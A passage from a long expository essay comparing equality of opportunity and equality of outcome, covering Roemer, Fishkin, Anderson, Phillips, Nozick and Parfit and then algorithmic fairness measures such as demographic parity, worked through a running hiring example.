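| 60th centile | $52,000 | $37,000 | $44,500 |
| 90th centile | $58,000 | $43,000 | $50,500 |

Equal spending leaves a gap of $15,000 at every rank. Unequal spending closes it, while people who rank higher within their type still earn more. Here the policy works perfectly. In real cases no policy equalises outcomes at every rank, and Roemer needs a compromise. If v_t(p, φ) is the outcome of people in type t at rank p under policy φ, the best policy is the one that maximises

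∫₀¹ min_t v_t(p, φ) dp.

The goal is to maximize the average, over all ranks, of the worst-off type's outcome at each rank. In the example, this average is $35,000 with equal spending and $42,500 with unequal spending. Moving still more money to the disadvantaged type would make the advantaged type the worse-off one and lower the average.

In this example, the policy also leads to unequal pay for equal effort. With equal spending, two people whose effort is 1.25 both earn $45,000, whatever their type. With unequal spending, the disadvantaged one earns $52,500 and the advantaged one $37,500. Anyone who thinks that equal work deserves equal pay will find this unfair. Roemer answers that the same effort was much harder for the disadvantaged person. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer (2023) accepts that this answer needs a causal theory of why it was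 harder.

Nobody can observe effort directly, so Roemer infers it from results. If everyone in a type has faced the same policy, the person at the 60th centile of income within that type is assumed to be at the 60th centile of effort. Anything the listed circumstances do not explain, including luck and circumstances missing from the list, therefore counts as effort. Roemer admits this and calls the assumption politically conservative, because it understates the compensation due.

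The recommended changes are still large. Roemer and the labour economist Julian Betts studied the wages at age 30 of American men who were 16 in the late 1960s, when schools spent about $2,500 per pupil in 1989 dollars. They sorted the men into four types by their parents' education. To equalise opportunity on the same budget, schools would have had to spend $5,360 on each pupil whose parents had the least education and $1,110 on each pupil whose parents had the most. The difference is this large because school spending had little measured effect on wages, and Roemer notes that better estimates might narrow the gap.

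The choice of circumstances mattered greatly. Black men made up 38.1% of the lowest-paid fifth, and the policy based on parents' education would have reduced that share only to 35.3%. When Betts and Roemer sorted the men by race as well, the recommended amounts were $8,840 and $16,260 for the two Black types, and $2,610 and $679 for the two white types. The first policy would have raised average wages by 2.6%, and the second would have lowered them by 2%. Roemer's model cannot be used to decide which policy is fairer, because it takes the list of circumstances as given. Roemer wants each society to supply the list from its own views about responsibility.

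Roemer's model also brings equality of opportunity closer to equality of outcome. If people at the same rank within their types get the same outcome, all types have the same distribution of outcomes and the same average. Equality of opportunity between individuals then requires equality of outcome between types, though large inequalities remain within each type. If the employer with 600 jobs treated group membership as the only circumstance, groups A and B would get 300 jobs each. Heidari and colleagues have adapted Roemer's model to algorithms.

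But Roemer does not want every selector to follow this rule. Nobody thinks that professional basketball should equalise opportunities for short players, because millions of fans would get a duller game. Surgeons should qualify on merit alone, because bad surgeons harm patients. Medical schools should weigh both merit and opportunity, and spending on early childhood should aim only to equalise children's achievements. Compensating people for disadvantage burdens others least when it happens early in life.

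David Jenkins, of the University of Warwick, objects that rank within a type does not measure responsible action. The model assumes that efforts made in radically unequal circumstances are comparable, and that sorting people into types removes the influence of circumstance. Two people of the same type may differ in health or in how their parents treated them, and the model counts the difference as effort. Roemer replies to such critics that social science aims to be approximately right. That is a fair defence for a school budget, where errors average out over thousands of pupils, but a much weaker one when a rank decides whether one person gets a job.

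### Merit, equal chances and the family

Some parents give their children more help than others do, long before those children compete for jobs. James Fishkin argues in *Justice, Equal Opportunity and the Family* that this creates a conflict between three principles that most liberals hold: jobs should go to the best qualified, children should have equal life chances, and parents should be free to bring up their own children. Even under the best conditions, commitment to any two of these principles rules out the third.

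Suppose that jobs go to the best qualified and parents are free to help their children. Some parents will help more or better than others, and their children will get more of the good jobs, so life chances will be unequal. To make them equal, either the state would have to stop parents from passing on advantages, or employers would have to stop selecting the best qualified. Rawls admitted that fair opportunity can be realised only imperfectly as long as some form of the family exists.

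The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift reply that the value of family life does not justify everything that parents do for their children. To have a close relationship with their children, parents need to do some things with them, such as reading bedtime stories, but they do not need to pay for expensive private schools or set up trust funds. A state could therefore restrict private schooling without harming what is most valuable in families. This reduces the conflict but does not remove it, since bedtime stories also give children an advantage. Roemer would not restrict what parents do and would instead pay for enough staff to read to every child.

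Others would make less depend on winning any one competition. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin describes education as a "bottleneck", because success in one early competition opens the way to most later ones. If people had more routes to a good life, and more chances to start on them late, a parent's early help would matter less. James Fishkin's argument is convincing against anyone who wants all three principles in full. A society can still have a good deal of each, but the argument does mean that no employer can expect all its applicants to have had equal chances.

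### Anderson's attack on luck egalitarianism

Luck egalitarianism got its name from a critic. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who recalls coining the term in a 2014 interview with Simon Cushing, thinks that egalitarians went wrong when they made it their aim to compensate people for bad luck. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, argues that this fails to treat citizens with equal respect, for three reasons:

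- It abandons people whose misfortune is their own fault, or else saves them by paternalism. A driver who declined insurance and then crashed would have no claim to treatment.
- It gives people help because they are inferior to others in talents or personal qualities, which expresses pity.
- It requires officials to make intrusive judgments about how responsibly people have behaved.

Knight (2005), in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*, answers each of these objections. Knight says no leading luck egalitarian would leave the driver by the roadside. A humane society will treat the injured anyway, so it may fairly tax everyone in advance to stop the careless from living at the expense of the careful. On pity, Knight argues that people who see their own success as luck have no reason to look down on the less lucky. On intrusion, Knight compares the questions to those asked by any insurer who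 expects honest claims.

The first reply works only because it appeals to something other than luck, and Knight says openly that luck egalitarianism here "gives way to urgent need". Anderson is therefore right that the distinction between choice and luck cannot be the whole of justice, though most luck egalitarians never claimed it was. Knight's answer about intrusion is less convincing, since people can choose an insurer more freely than a state. Roemer's answer is better, because a health ministry that wants rich and poor to live equally long need not ask any patient about smoking. It can give everyone with the same disease the same treatment and put more money into diseases that mainly afflict the poor.

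Anderson's own ideal is *democratic equality*, a society in which nobody oppresses anybody and all citizens can always take part as equals. It guarantees everyone the means to live, work and vote as an equal, whether or not they deserve them. Knight objects that the guarantee is too low, because once everyone has reached it, Anderson's theory would allow children to inherit vast advantages from their parents. The objection matters for selection because most applicants for good jobs and university places are already above any such minimum and still want to know whether the competition between them is fair.

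### Cavanagh's case against the ideal

In *Against Equality of Opportunity* (2002), Matt Cavanagh rejects the ideal itself, arguing against both meritocracy and equal life chances. Cavanagh instead proposes two more modest aims: eliminating particular kinds of discrimination, including racial discrimination, and giving people enough opportunities, and enough help in using them, that most have some control over their lives.

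There is some reason to separate discrimination from merit, as Cavanagh does. The book argues that it can sometimes be economically rational for a white employer to discriminate against Black applicants, a passage that led to calls for Cavanagh's dismissal as an adviser to a British minister in 2004. If such discrimination can be rational, the case against it cannot rest only on the claim that it leads employers to hire worse workers. The restaurant owner's dilemma also supports the separation, because it is simpler to say that the owner must not discriminate, even at a cost, than to redefine merit until the minority candidate is the best qualified.

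The proposal to give people enough opportunities is less persuasive where places are scarce. In the warrior society, the wealthy could satisfy Cavanagh by offering the poor decent work and a say in how they live, while their own children continued to fill the warrior class. For goods that everyone can have, such as literacy, it may be enough for each person to have plenty. But in a competition, an advantage for one person puts the others at a disadvantage, so an applicant from group B who went to an adequate school may still lose the job to someone from group A who went to a better one.

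## Equality of outcome in political philosophy

Equality of outcome has far fewer defenders than equality of opportunity. Ronald Dworkin thought there was nothing to be said for it at all, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But people use the name for three different claims, and Dworkin's dismissal is plausible for only the first:

- *Equality between individuals*: every person should end up with an equal share of some good.
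- *Equality between groups*: social groups, such as men and women, should end up with equal shares on average.
- *Outcomes as evidence*: if social groups end up with unequal shares on average, their members did not have equal opportunities.

Someone who cares only about opportunity can accept the claim about evidence, and many people who seem to demand equal outcomes are really making that claim.

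### Equal shares for every individual

The playwright George Bernard Shaw was one of the few socialists to demand equal incomes for everybody. In lectures in 1914, Shaw proposed moving towards equal incomes gradually, through labour laws and taxes on income and wealth, and stopping once the remaining gaps had no significant social effect. The philosopher Christine Sypnowich, a present-day defender of equality of outcome, cares less about money. Queen's University reports that Sypnowich wants people to live equally flourishing lives, not merely to have the chance to.

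Equal outcomes often require unequal treatment. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Equality* (2025) gives the example of health care, where making people equally healthy requires giving more care to the sick. Equality of outcome is most attractive for goods that everybody can have and nobody should go without. Stanford University's *Equality of Outcome* mentions literacy, since what matters is that children actually learn to read, and a child can miss an opportunity to learn. But if ten children want each place at a school, the school can give them equal outcomes only by admitting none of them.

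Few egalitarians insist on strictly equal shares. Stark (2017), in *The Presumption of Equality*, notes that many treat equal division as a starting point and require a reason for departing from it. Stark thinks the existing arguments for even this weaker view are unsound.

### Tawney on classes

In *Equality*, the English historian R. H. Tawney (1931) argues for more equality between groups while accepting that individuals' natural endowments "differ profoundly". He thinks a civilised society should try to remove only the inequalities that come from its own organisation, above all those between social classes. He expects individual talents to flourish more once class matters less.

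Any theory of equality between groups has to explain which groups count, because a population can be divided in endless ways. Tawney answers by distinguishing classes from occupations. Postmen, bricklayers and engineers do different work and often have opposed economic interests, but they do not differ in status, education and power as the upper and lower classes do.

Equality between groups also permits enormous inequality within them. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, ten people of each sex earn $1 million a year and everybody else earns $10,000. Men and women each earn $19,900 on average, so the town has equality between the sexes, although 99% of its people are poor.

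Tawney had a separate complaint about societies of this kind, and compared people who are content with equality of opportunity to tadpoles who accept their lot because a few of them will become frogs. The complaint applies even if every tadpole has the same chance, or if every pond produces the same number of frogs, since most tadpoles will still die as tadpoles. The comparison is therefore an argument for narrowing the gap between winners and losers, and it gives no guidance on who should win.

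### Johnson's "equality as a result"

The best-known call for equal results was US President Lyndon Johnson's speech at Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington. In *To Fulfill These Rights*, Johnson (1965) argued that civil rights laws were not enough, because it is not fair to bring a man who has spent years in chains to the starting line of a race and tell him he is free to compete. Johnson called for "equality as a fact and equality as a result".

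Although the phrase sounds like a demand for equal group shares, Johnson went on to describe the task as giving Black Americans "the same chance as every other American" to learn, work and develop their abilities. He supported the phrase with group statistics. Black unemployment had been about the same as white unemployment 35 years earlier but was now twice as high, and between 1952 and 1963 the median income of Black families had fallen from 57% to 53% of that of white families. He also said that people of all races are born with the same range of abilities, which their families, neighbourhoods and schools then stretch or stunt. If so, the gaps matter because they are evidence of unequal chances. *John Rawls and Fair Equality of Opportunity* (Blog of the APA, 2022) uses the speech to explain Rawls's principle of fair opportunity.

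The historian Leah Gordon calls Johnson's phrase ambiguous. In *Equality of Results Revisited*, Gordon (2023) warns that people who object to unequal results must say what caused them, or they may seem to blame culture or biology instead of unjust institutions. Johnson did blame slavery, past injustice and present prejudice, but he also said the breakdown of Black families was perhaps the most important factor. Although he held white America responsible for that too, a listener could easily remember only the part about families.

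### Phillips's argument from outcomes to opportunities

The British political theorist Anne Phillips made the inference from unequal results to unequal chances explicit. Phillips (2004), in *Defending equality of outcome*, argued that anyone who takes equality of opportunity seriously should expect equal outcomes between the sexes and between racial groups. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is:

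1. If two groups have equal opportunities, any lasting gap between their outcomes must come from a difference in talents or preferences.
2. Talents are not distributed by sex or race.
3. Preferences are not distributed by sex or race either, unless unequal conditions have made them so.
4. So a lasting gap between the sexes or between racial groups shows that their opportunities were unequal.
5. So outcomes are the test of whether opportunities were equal.

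The first premise leaves out luck, which matters only when numbers are small. If a lottery filled the 600 jobs in the hiring example, each group would get between 280 and 320 jobs about 95% of the time, so luck could not explain a split of 500 to 100. But if a shop drew lots to fill six jobs from ten applicants in each group, one group or the other would get at least five jobs about one time in seven.

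It also leaves out differences in people's circumstances. The philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards, in *Only X%*, criticises the common argument that because justice demands sexual equality and only a small percentage of senior managers are women, women must still suffer injustice. Radcliffe Richards thinks the word "equality" changes meaning halfway through. Justice demands impartiality, which means nobody should bear a disadvantage that the accepted principles cannot justify. The percentage of managers who are women concerns a different kind of equality, and unequal numbers can have causes other than partiality. Pregnancy and breastfeeding, for example, take up time that women could otherwise spend on a career. If John Stuart Mill had won full legal equality for women in 1869, he would not have expected them to match men's achievements outside the home.

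Phillips's supporters can answer that how much pregnancy harms a woman's career depends on how society is arranged. Parental leave and nurseries would reduce the harm, and on Bernard Williams's account, a disadvantage that reform could remove is a shortfall in opportunity. Radcliffe Richards replies that a woman who does worse as a manager because she has small children has not suffered discrimination, even if society ought to help her. Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by opportunity. The first premise is false if equal opportunity requires only that employers not discriminate. It is much more plausible if equal opportunity requires society to remove every disadvantage it can, but then a gap is much weaker evidence that any particular employer behaved badly.

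The premise about talents is most plausible for the abilities people are born with, but even there it has exceptions. Men have more upper-body strength than women on average, so a fair test for a job that requires it will pass more men. Johnson's claim that all races are born with the same range of abilities is also not enough to support the argument, because two groups can have the same range but different averages.

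Employers, however, select people for developed abilities. If worse schools explain group B's lower base rate, Phillips is right to infer an injustice, but it happened years before anybody applied. Researchers therefore often compare people with the same credentials and measure the remaining gap, as Encyclopedia.com's *Equality of Opportunity* describes. That method is better for judging the employer but worse for judging the society, because it doesn't count the effects of bad schools as unjust.

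### Can preferences explain a gap innocently?

The premise about preferences is the hardest to defend, because some groups do want different things. For example, few members of a religion that forbids alcohol become brewers, even when nobody excludes them. Phillips's argument is stronger for sex and race because, unlike a religion, they are not defined by shared values.

Suppose, though, that 1,000 men and 1,000 women are equally able, and that 40% of the men and 20% of the women want a job with very long hours. If half of the applicants of each sex succeed, the employer hires 200 men and 100 women. The gap in hires comes entirely from who applied. Preferences can explain this gap much more easily than they can explain a gap between the success rates of men and women who all want the job. They could still affect success rates indirectly, for instance if fewer women had chosen a relevant degree.

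The usual reply is that unjust conditions shaped the preferences. Radcliffe Richards recounts that when Mill's opponents claimed that women wanted their subordinate position, Mill answered that girls had learned from infancy to conform to a feminine ideal, and that many wives who wished to protest did not dare. Boston Review's *Beyond Choice* (2023) goes further and argues that choice has only a marginal effect on how well most people's lives go, which depends mostly on where they started and the opportunities their society offers.

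The reply that unjust conditions shaped people's preferences is often true, but it can make the argument circular. If a defender of Phillips attributes every difference in preferences to injustice, no evidence could show that a gap arose without it. The defender needs a way to identify unjustly shaped preferences without relying on the gap itself, such as changing the conditions and observing what people do. If many more women apply for the long-hours job once the firm opens a nursery, the lack of childcare had been deterring them rather than the work itself. If nothing changes even after the nursery opens and other plausible obstacles are removed, it becomes more likely that the gap reflects preferences that injustice did not shape.

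The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion. A large, lasting gap between the sexes or between racial groups is good evidence of unequal opportunity somewhere, and anyone who thinks opportunities were equal should have to explain the gap. But outcomes cannot be the only test, because equal outcomes do not prove that opportunities were equal. An employer who discriminates against women will still hire equal numbers of men and women if the women who apply are better qualified by just enough to offset the discrimination.

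Phillips did not think equality of opportunity, even in this broad sense, was enough for egalitarian politics. In *Debating Opportunities, Outcomes and Democracy*, Armstrong (2006) sides with her against Iris Young, another political theorist, who hoped to make the ideal radical enough to suffice on its own.

### Chambers on what happens after the contest

Most theories of equal opportunity are about what happens before a competition, such as whether family, school or even genes gave an eighteen-year-old an unfair advantage in applying for a job or a university place. The political philosopher Clare Chambers asks what happens to the same person afterwards. *Each outcome is another opportunity* (Chambers, 2009) introduces the term *Moment of Equal Opportunity* for a point in life at which a theory requires opportunities to be equal and after which it does not.

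In the hiring example, suppose the first employer hires 500 people from group A and 100 from group B. Five years later, a second employer has 300 senior posts that require experience. All 600 earlier hires apply, all are now equally good, and the second employer chooses among them by lot. On average, A gets 250 of the posts and B gets 50. The second employer has been fair to every applicant but has reproduced the first employer's five-to-one ratio.

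Chambers argues that this leaves liberal egalitarians with a dilemma. If their theory has a Moment of Equal Opportunity, it is inconsistent, because the kinds of unjust inequality that made them want equal opportunity keep arising later in life and the theory does not address them. If they instead try to equalise opportunities throughout life, the theory becomes impossible to carry out. Chambers lists problems of knowledge, efficiency and incentives, as well as counter-intuitive results. For example, a hospital choosing a senior surgeon would have to work out how much of each candidate's skill came from an earlier lucky appointment. It might then have to prefer somebody who had never operated, and young surgeons would have less reason to build skills that later employers would discount.

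The same thing happens between generations, because parents pass on their advantages. Chambers uses the link between outcomes and opportunities to criticise liberal theories of equal opportunity, but the philosopher Gina Schouten, writing in Boston Review (2023), uses it to defend the ideal. If genuinely equal opportunity requires much more equal outcomes, people who already believe in equal opportunity have a reason to support more equal outcomes.

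Chambers's dilemma is most serious for outcomes that help people or their children to win the next contest. Work experience, contacts and wealth to pass on all do this, but a longer holiday mostly does not. A society could therefore reduce the advantage that past winners have in later contests without making all outcomes equal, for example by offering more training to people who start late. It could hardly remove that advantage altogether, because people learn most jobs partly by doing them.

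### Dworkin's objection about choice

Dworkin objects that equality of outcome between individuals ignores choice. To keep everyone's wealth equal whatever they did, the state would have to keep taking from people who work and save to give to people who do neither. Stanford University adds the case of voluntary gambling, where the difference between the winner and the loser would be unfair under equality of outcome even though both agreed to the bet.

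Schouten answers that very few inequalities result fully from choices for which people are responsible. This weakens the objection but, in Schouten's view, does not remove it. People deserve second and third chances when a way of life does not work out, but it is doubtful that someone born into privilege should get a fourth chance if that deprives someone else of a first. Unlike strict equality of outcome, equality of opportunity can explain this doubt.

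The objection has much less force against equality between groups. Every large group contains hard-working people and idle ones. If the proportions are the same in each group, the groups will have the same average outcomes even when people bear the full consequences of their choices. Choice upsets equality between groups only if the groups choose differently, and Phillips's third premise already raised the question of whether they do.

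Individuals can still object to how equal outcomes are reached. If the employer reaches equal numbers by holding applicants from A to a higher standard, somebody from A may lose a job to a person from B who is less qualified and made less effort. Radcliffe Richards argues that a principle of equal outcomes between the sexes would conflict with Mill's impartiality. This harm to individuals is a real drawback of equality between groups, but how serious it is depends on whether the employer's original standard was a fair measure.

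### Nozick's objection about free exchange

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that freedom upsets any fixed pattern of distribution. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks readers to start from whatever distribution they think just, such as equal shares. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, so the shares are no longer equal, but everyone paid willingly. To keep the shares equal, the state would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the proceeds away.

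G. A. Cohen replied that the payments also affect people who never agreed to them. Chamberlain's wealth may give him power over others, and children not yet born will grow up in a less equal society. Critics also point out that Nozick assumes people were entitled to transfer their original shares free of tax, which an egalitarian would deny.

Free exchange disrupts equality between groups less than equality between individuals. When men and women pay to watch both male and female stars, individuals become very unequal, but many of the transfers cancel out in the group averages. The averages diverge only if money flows steadily towards one group, which sometimes happens because of prejudice, as with the restaurant customers who would not accept a minority waiter.

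Nozick would still reject a rule that fixed group shares, because he thought a distribution is just if it came about by just steps, whatever it looks like. But he rejected enforced equality of opportunity for much the same reason, since providing it means taking resources other people are entitled to. His argument therefore doesn't support equal opportunity over equal outcomes. Nozick's theory also requires compensation for past injustice, so it may permit some redistribution between groups if, as Johnson said, the gap between Black and white Americans goes back to slavery.

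### Parfit's levelling-down objection

In a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit popularized an objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, it would be in one way better if everyone who can see became blind, because the sighted and the blind would then be equal, even though nobody would benefit. Parfit thought that many people drawn to equality really hold a different view, that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. That view never implies that we should harm one person without helping another.

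Some egalitarians accept the conclusion about blindness and deny that it is absurd. They say equality is one of several values, so mass blinding could be better in one respect and still be terrible overall. Others avoid the objection because they do not think inequality is bad in itself. They object to an inequality only when somebody produced it unjustly, which is not true of natural blindness.

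Levelling down can also happen between groups. The employer who hired 500 people from A and 100 from B could equalise the selection rates by dismissing 400 people from A at random. Each group would then have 100 jobs, and the number of qualified people employed would fall from about 457 to 137. Some fairness software has similarly closed gaps by making results worse for one group without improving them for the other. Someone who values equality between groups for its own sake has to accept that the dismissals are an improvement in one respect.

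If the employer has to fill all 600 jobs, however, every job that A loses goes to somebody from B, so equalising the numbers is not levelling down. The levelling-down objection also fails against people who use outcomes only as evidence. They have no reason to want the 400 dismissals, because the dismissals would leave a B applicant's chance of a job unchanged at 10%.

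## Equal outcomes as a rule for algorithms

Before a program can aim at equal shares for groups, somebody has to turn that aim into a condition that a computer can check. The usual choice is *demographic parity*, which requires the algorithm to select the same share of every group:

P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B)

Researchers also call this statistical parity, or independence, because it makes selection statistically independent of group membership. Dwork and colleagues show that under parity, learning that an applicant got a job gives no clue to their group. Under the employer's original policy, five in six hires come from A, so learning that an applicant was hired is a strong clue that they belong to A.

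The formula for parity does not include the label, which in hiring is whether an applicant was qualified. An auditor can therefore check parity from a list of applicants and a list of hires. Much of the appeal of parity, and most of the objections to it, come from leaving out the label.

### The hiring example under parity

If an employer has 600 jobs and two groups of 1,000 applicants, parity means giving 300 jobs to each group. The employer does best by drawing lots among the high scorers in each group.

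| | A, original policy | B, original policy | A, parity | B, parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 500 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Qualified people hired | 400 | about 57 | 240 | about 171 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 23% | 48% | 69% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6% | 12% | 17% |
| Precision | 80% | 57% | 80% | 57% |

Under parity, the number of qualified hires falls from about 457 to about 411, a loss of one in ten. Qualified people from A used to be 57 percentage points more likely to be hired than qualified people from B. Now those from B are 21 points more likely to be hired, so equally qualified people still have unequal chances.

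### Two looser versions

Exact equality is stricter than most people want, so a common relaxation sets a minimum ratio between the selection rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes a version with a ratio of 80%, whose inventors linked it to the four-fifths rule in American employment law. The employer's original policy has a ratio of 10 to 50, or 20%. To reach 80%, the employer would hire 333 people from A and 267 from B, of whom about 419 would be qualified.

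The ratio between two groups' selection rates can mislead when the groups are small. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that audits of small subgroups often report violations that are only noise. For example, if every applicant in two groups of 20 has a 30% chance of selection, the ratio will fall below 80% by chance about three times in five.

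The other relaxation requires parity only among people who match on a permitted factor. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of defendants awaiting trial. Courts would have to detain equal shares of Black and white defendants with the same number of past convictions, but the overall detention rates could still differ. If the permitted factor is the test score, A gets 353 jobs and B gets 247, the same split as under individual fairness measured by test score.

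Each permitted factor moves the rule from equality of outcome towards equality of opportunity, because groups that differ on that factor may have different outcomes. A dishonest employer could exploit this by requiring a degree that the job does not need and then treating graduates from both groups alike.

### Three ways to enforce parity

Engineers can change the data before training, add a penalty during training, or adjust the decisions afterwards.

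*Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) reviews several ways to change the data, including *massaging*, which alters some of the recorded labels, and *reweighing*, which keeps the labels but makes some records count for more. In reweighing, each record gets the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

Suppose the employer's past records look like the example, with 500 good workers out of 1,000 in A and 250 out of 1,000 in B. A good worker from B then counts as 1.5 people and a good worker from A as 0.75, so 37.5% of each group appears qualified. A model trained on the weighted records gives high scorers from both groups the same probability of being qualified, 71%, so the employer no longer has a reason to prefer those from A. But this does not produce parity, because more members of A score high. If the employer draws lots among all the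 high scorers, A still gets 353 jobs. A technique called *repair* guarantees parity by replacing each person's score with their rank within their own group.

The second approach changes what the training procedure tries to minimise. *Fair Decision-making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes adding a fairness definition to the objective, which for parity gives

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap in selection rates.

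The number λ sets how much accuracy the engineer will give up to close the gap. In the hiring example, moving one job from A to B closes the gap by 0.2 percentage points and loses 0.23 qualified hires. An employer therefore moves jobs until it reaches parity if it would give up more than 1.14 qualified hires per percentage point, and changes nothing if it would give up less. With a finer test, each further move would lose more qualified hires than the last, and many employers would stop partway. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) mentions a different method, in which the engineer uses a second model to infer each person's protected attribute from the first model's predictions, and trains the first model to make that inference as hard as possible.

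The third approach leaves the scores alone and sets a different threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that this is the best way to satisfy parity when scores vary continuously. Parity fixes the share that the selector must take from each group, so the selector does best by taking the highest scorers in each. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) extends the result to a much wider range of fairness measures and shows that the best rule can be an upper limit, which selects the people in a group who score *below* the threshold.

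The choice between these approaches may matter less than it seems. *Fairness vs Performance* includes an algorithm that never used the protected attribute but still ended up with different thresholds for different groups, because the other features largely revealed group membership. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, cite a study by Michael Lohaus and colleagues in which several ways of enforcing parity led to statistically indistinguishable decisions about individuals. Someone who objects to group-specific thresholds therefore has reason to object to the other methods too.

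### Reasons to want equal selection rates

Parity is most useful when the recorded outcomes can't be trusted. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it when the measurement of the outcome is flawed or biased, and Mittelstadt and colleagues list hiring, lending and education among the areas where past data are likely to reflect prejudice. Suppose that two groups, A and B, are equally able, but a test unfairly takes ten points off everyone in B. If an employer hires the same share from the top of each group, it hires the same people a fair test would have picked, without needing to know the size of the error. This argument depends on the groups being equally able. If B also has fewer qualified members, for instance because of worse schools, parity corrects for more than the test's error.

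Some people would want parity even then, because they think the bad schools are themselves an injustice. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, examine when this is a good argument. They distinguish a person's potential at birth, the abilities the person later develops, and the record of those abilities that a selector sees. *Life's bias* is whatever makes groups with equal potential develop different abilities, and *measurement bias* is whatever makes the record misrepresent those abilities.

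Measurement bias and life's bias can both affect the same decision. Suppose a bank's data show that women repay loans less often than men. Lenders may have been more patient with men who paid late, which would be measurement bias. Women may also be more likely to raise children alone, which makes it harder to repay and would be life's bias. A woman is not responsible for the lenders' leniency towards men or for the social structures that leave more women as single parents, so it seems unfair for her to lose a loan because of either.

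But some of life's bias may be just, such as a difference in ability that arises because parents in one culture read more bedtime stories. Hertweck and colleagues therefore conclude that a selector should use parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and either measurement bias or *unjust* life's bias has produced a difference between them.

The rule resembles Anne Phillips's argument, which also starts from the premise that sexes and races have equal talents. But Phillips treats unequal outcomes as a sign of injustice, while the rule is meant to correct the injustice by making outcomes equal. The correction is imprecise because the 200 extra jobs in the hiring example go to B's high scorers, who may be the people whom bad schools harmed least. The applicants who suffered most from those schools probably scored low and so get none of the extra jobs.

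Hertweck and colleagues then reject the rule, using one counterexample to each half. In the first, parity seems right although there has been no injustice. After a flood, an algorithm sends drones to rescue people. Most members of one group live in a crowded city, where a drone is more likely to find somebody to save, and most members of the other live in the suburbs. An algorithm that maximises the number of lives saved gives city people perhaps ten times the chance of rescue. Nobody forced either group to live where it does, and the measurements are accurate. But people in the suburbs deserve rescue just as much, so Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for equal rescue rates, though they would let the algorithm depart from them somewhat to save more lives.

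The strong intuition here is about suburbs rather than groups. If both groups lived in the city and the suburbs in equal proportions, the original algorithm would already satisfy parity, but people in the suburbs would still have a tenth of the chance that people in the city have. If people have equal claims to a good, that is a reason to give *individuals* equal chances, and parity between groups does this only when group membership happens to match whatever is lowering people's chances.

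### Choosing carelessly from one group

Because parity ignores qualifications, an employer can satisfy it in bad faith. Dwork and colleagues describe an employer who picks unqualified members of a minority so that their failure will justify future discrimination. They also mention firms that know auditors will count minority interviews, so they invite enough minority candidates but take little care to invite the best.

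In the hiring example, the employer could take 300 high scorers from A and 300 randomly chosen people from B. The selection rates would be equal, but 80% of the hires from A would be qualified and only 25% of those from B. Hardt and colleagues add that this can happen without malice. If the employer has little data on B, its algorithm may be unable to tell qualified applicants in B from unqualified ones.

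Defenders of parity can reply that it was never meant to be the only rule. An employer that wants good workers has no reason to choose them badly, and a regulator can add a second condition to stop employers who do so anyway. Dwork and colleagues' procedure for enforcing parity already includes such a condition, because it keeps similar people's chances similar within each group. It matches each member of the disadvantaged group with similar members of the other group, spreading the matches evenly across that whole group. Each member of the disadvantaged group then gets the average chance of their matches, so the employer cannot single out the weakest members of B.

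This answers the charge of bad faith, but even an honest employer would find that 43% of its hires from B were unqualified, compared with 20% of those from A. Colleagues could draw prejudiced conclusions from that difference, which only a better test or better schools would remove.

### Ruling out a perfect predictor

Hardt and colleagues also object that parity can forbid an algorithm that never makes a mistake. If the employer knew exactly who was qualified and had room for all 750 of them, it would hire 50% of A and 25% of B, which violates parity. If it had 600 places to fill, parity would require it to hire 50 unqualified people from B and reject 200 qualified people from A.

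Parity and perfect prediction conflict only when there are so many places that one group runs out of qualified applicants. B has 250 qualified applicants, so an employer with 500 jobs or fewer could give each group half the jobs without hiring anyone unqualified. A very selective university may never face the conflict, but a bank that lends to everybody likely to repay will face it quickly.

A defender of parity can answer that a predictor is no better than the label it is trained on, as the retail chain's ratings of "potential" showed. This reply fails when the label is clearly correct, as in Hertweck and colleagues' other counterexample. A painful congenital disease is more common in one group because discrimination has forced its members to live near factories that pollute the air. A perfect test detects the disease before birth, and a treatment cures it but causes monthly migraines. Parity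 would require leaving some sick children untreated or treating some healthy ones and giving them migraines. Every patient is better off with the accurate decision, so nobody has reason to prefer parity, even though injustice caused the difference in disease rates.

This case refutes the general rule, but it does not settle what to do about jobs, because nearly every applicant wants the job, whereas nobody wants a treatment they do not need. An unqualified applicant from B can complain that she would have been qualified if she had gone to a better school, and the accuracy of the prediction does not answer that complaint.

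Loans fall in between, since people want them but can be harmed by one they cannot repay. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, reports work by Lydia Liu and colleagues showing that parity in lending can leave a disadvantaged group worse off in the long run. If the 600 jobs were loans and "qualified" meant able to repay, the original policy would lead to about 43 defaults in B and parity to about 129. Whether B gained overall would depend on how much a default harms a borrower compared with how much a successful loan helps.

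### Levelling down in machine learning

Parity requires equal selection rates but does not specify how high they should be. An algorithm that selects everybody or nobody satisfies it. Engineers usually choose the most accurate model among those whose selection rates are close enough to equal. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this leads to *levelling down*, which Derek Parfit objected to because some people lose and nobody benefits.

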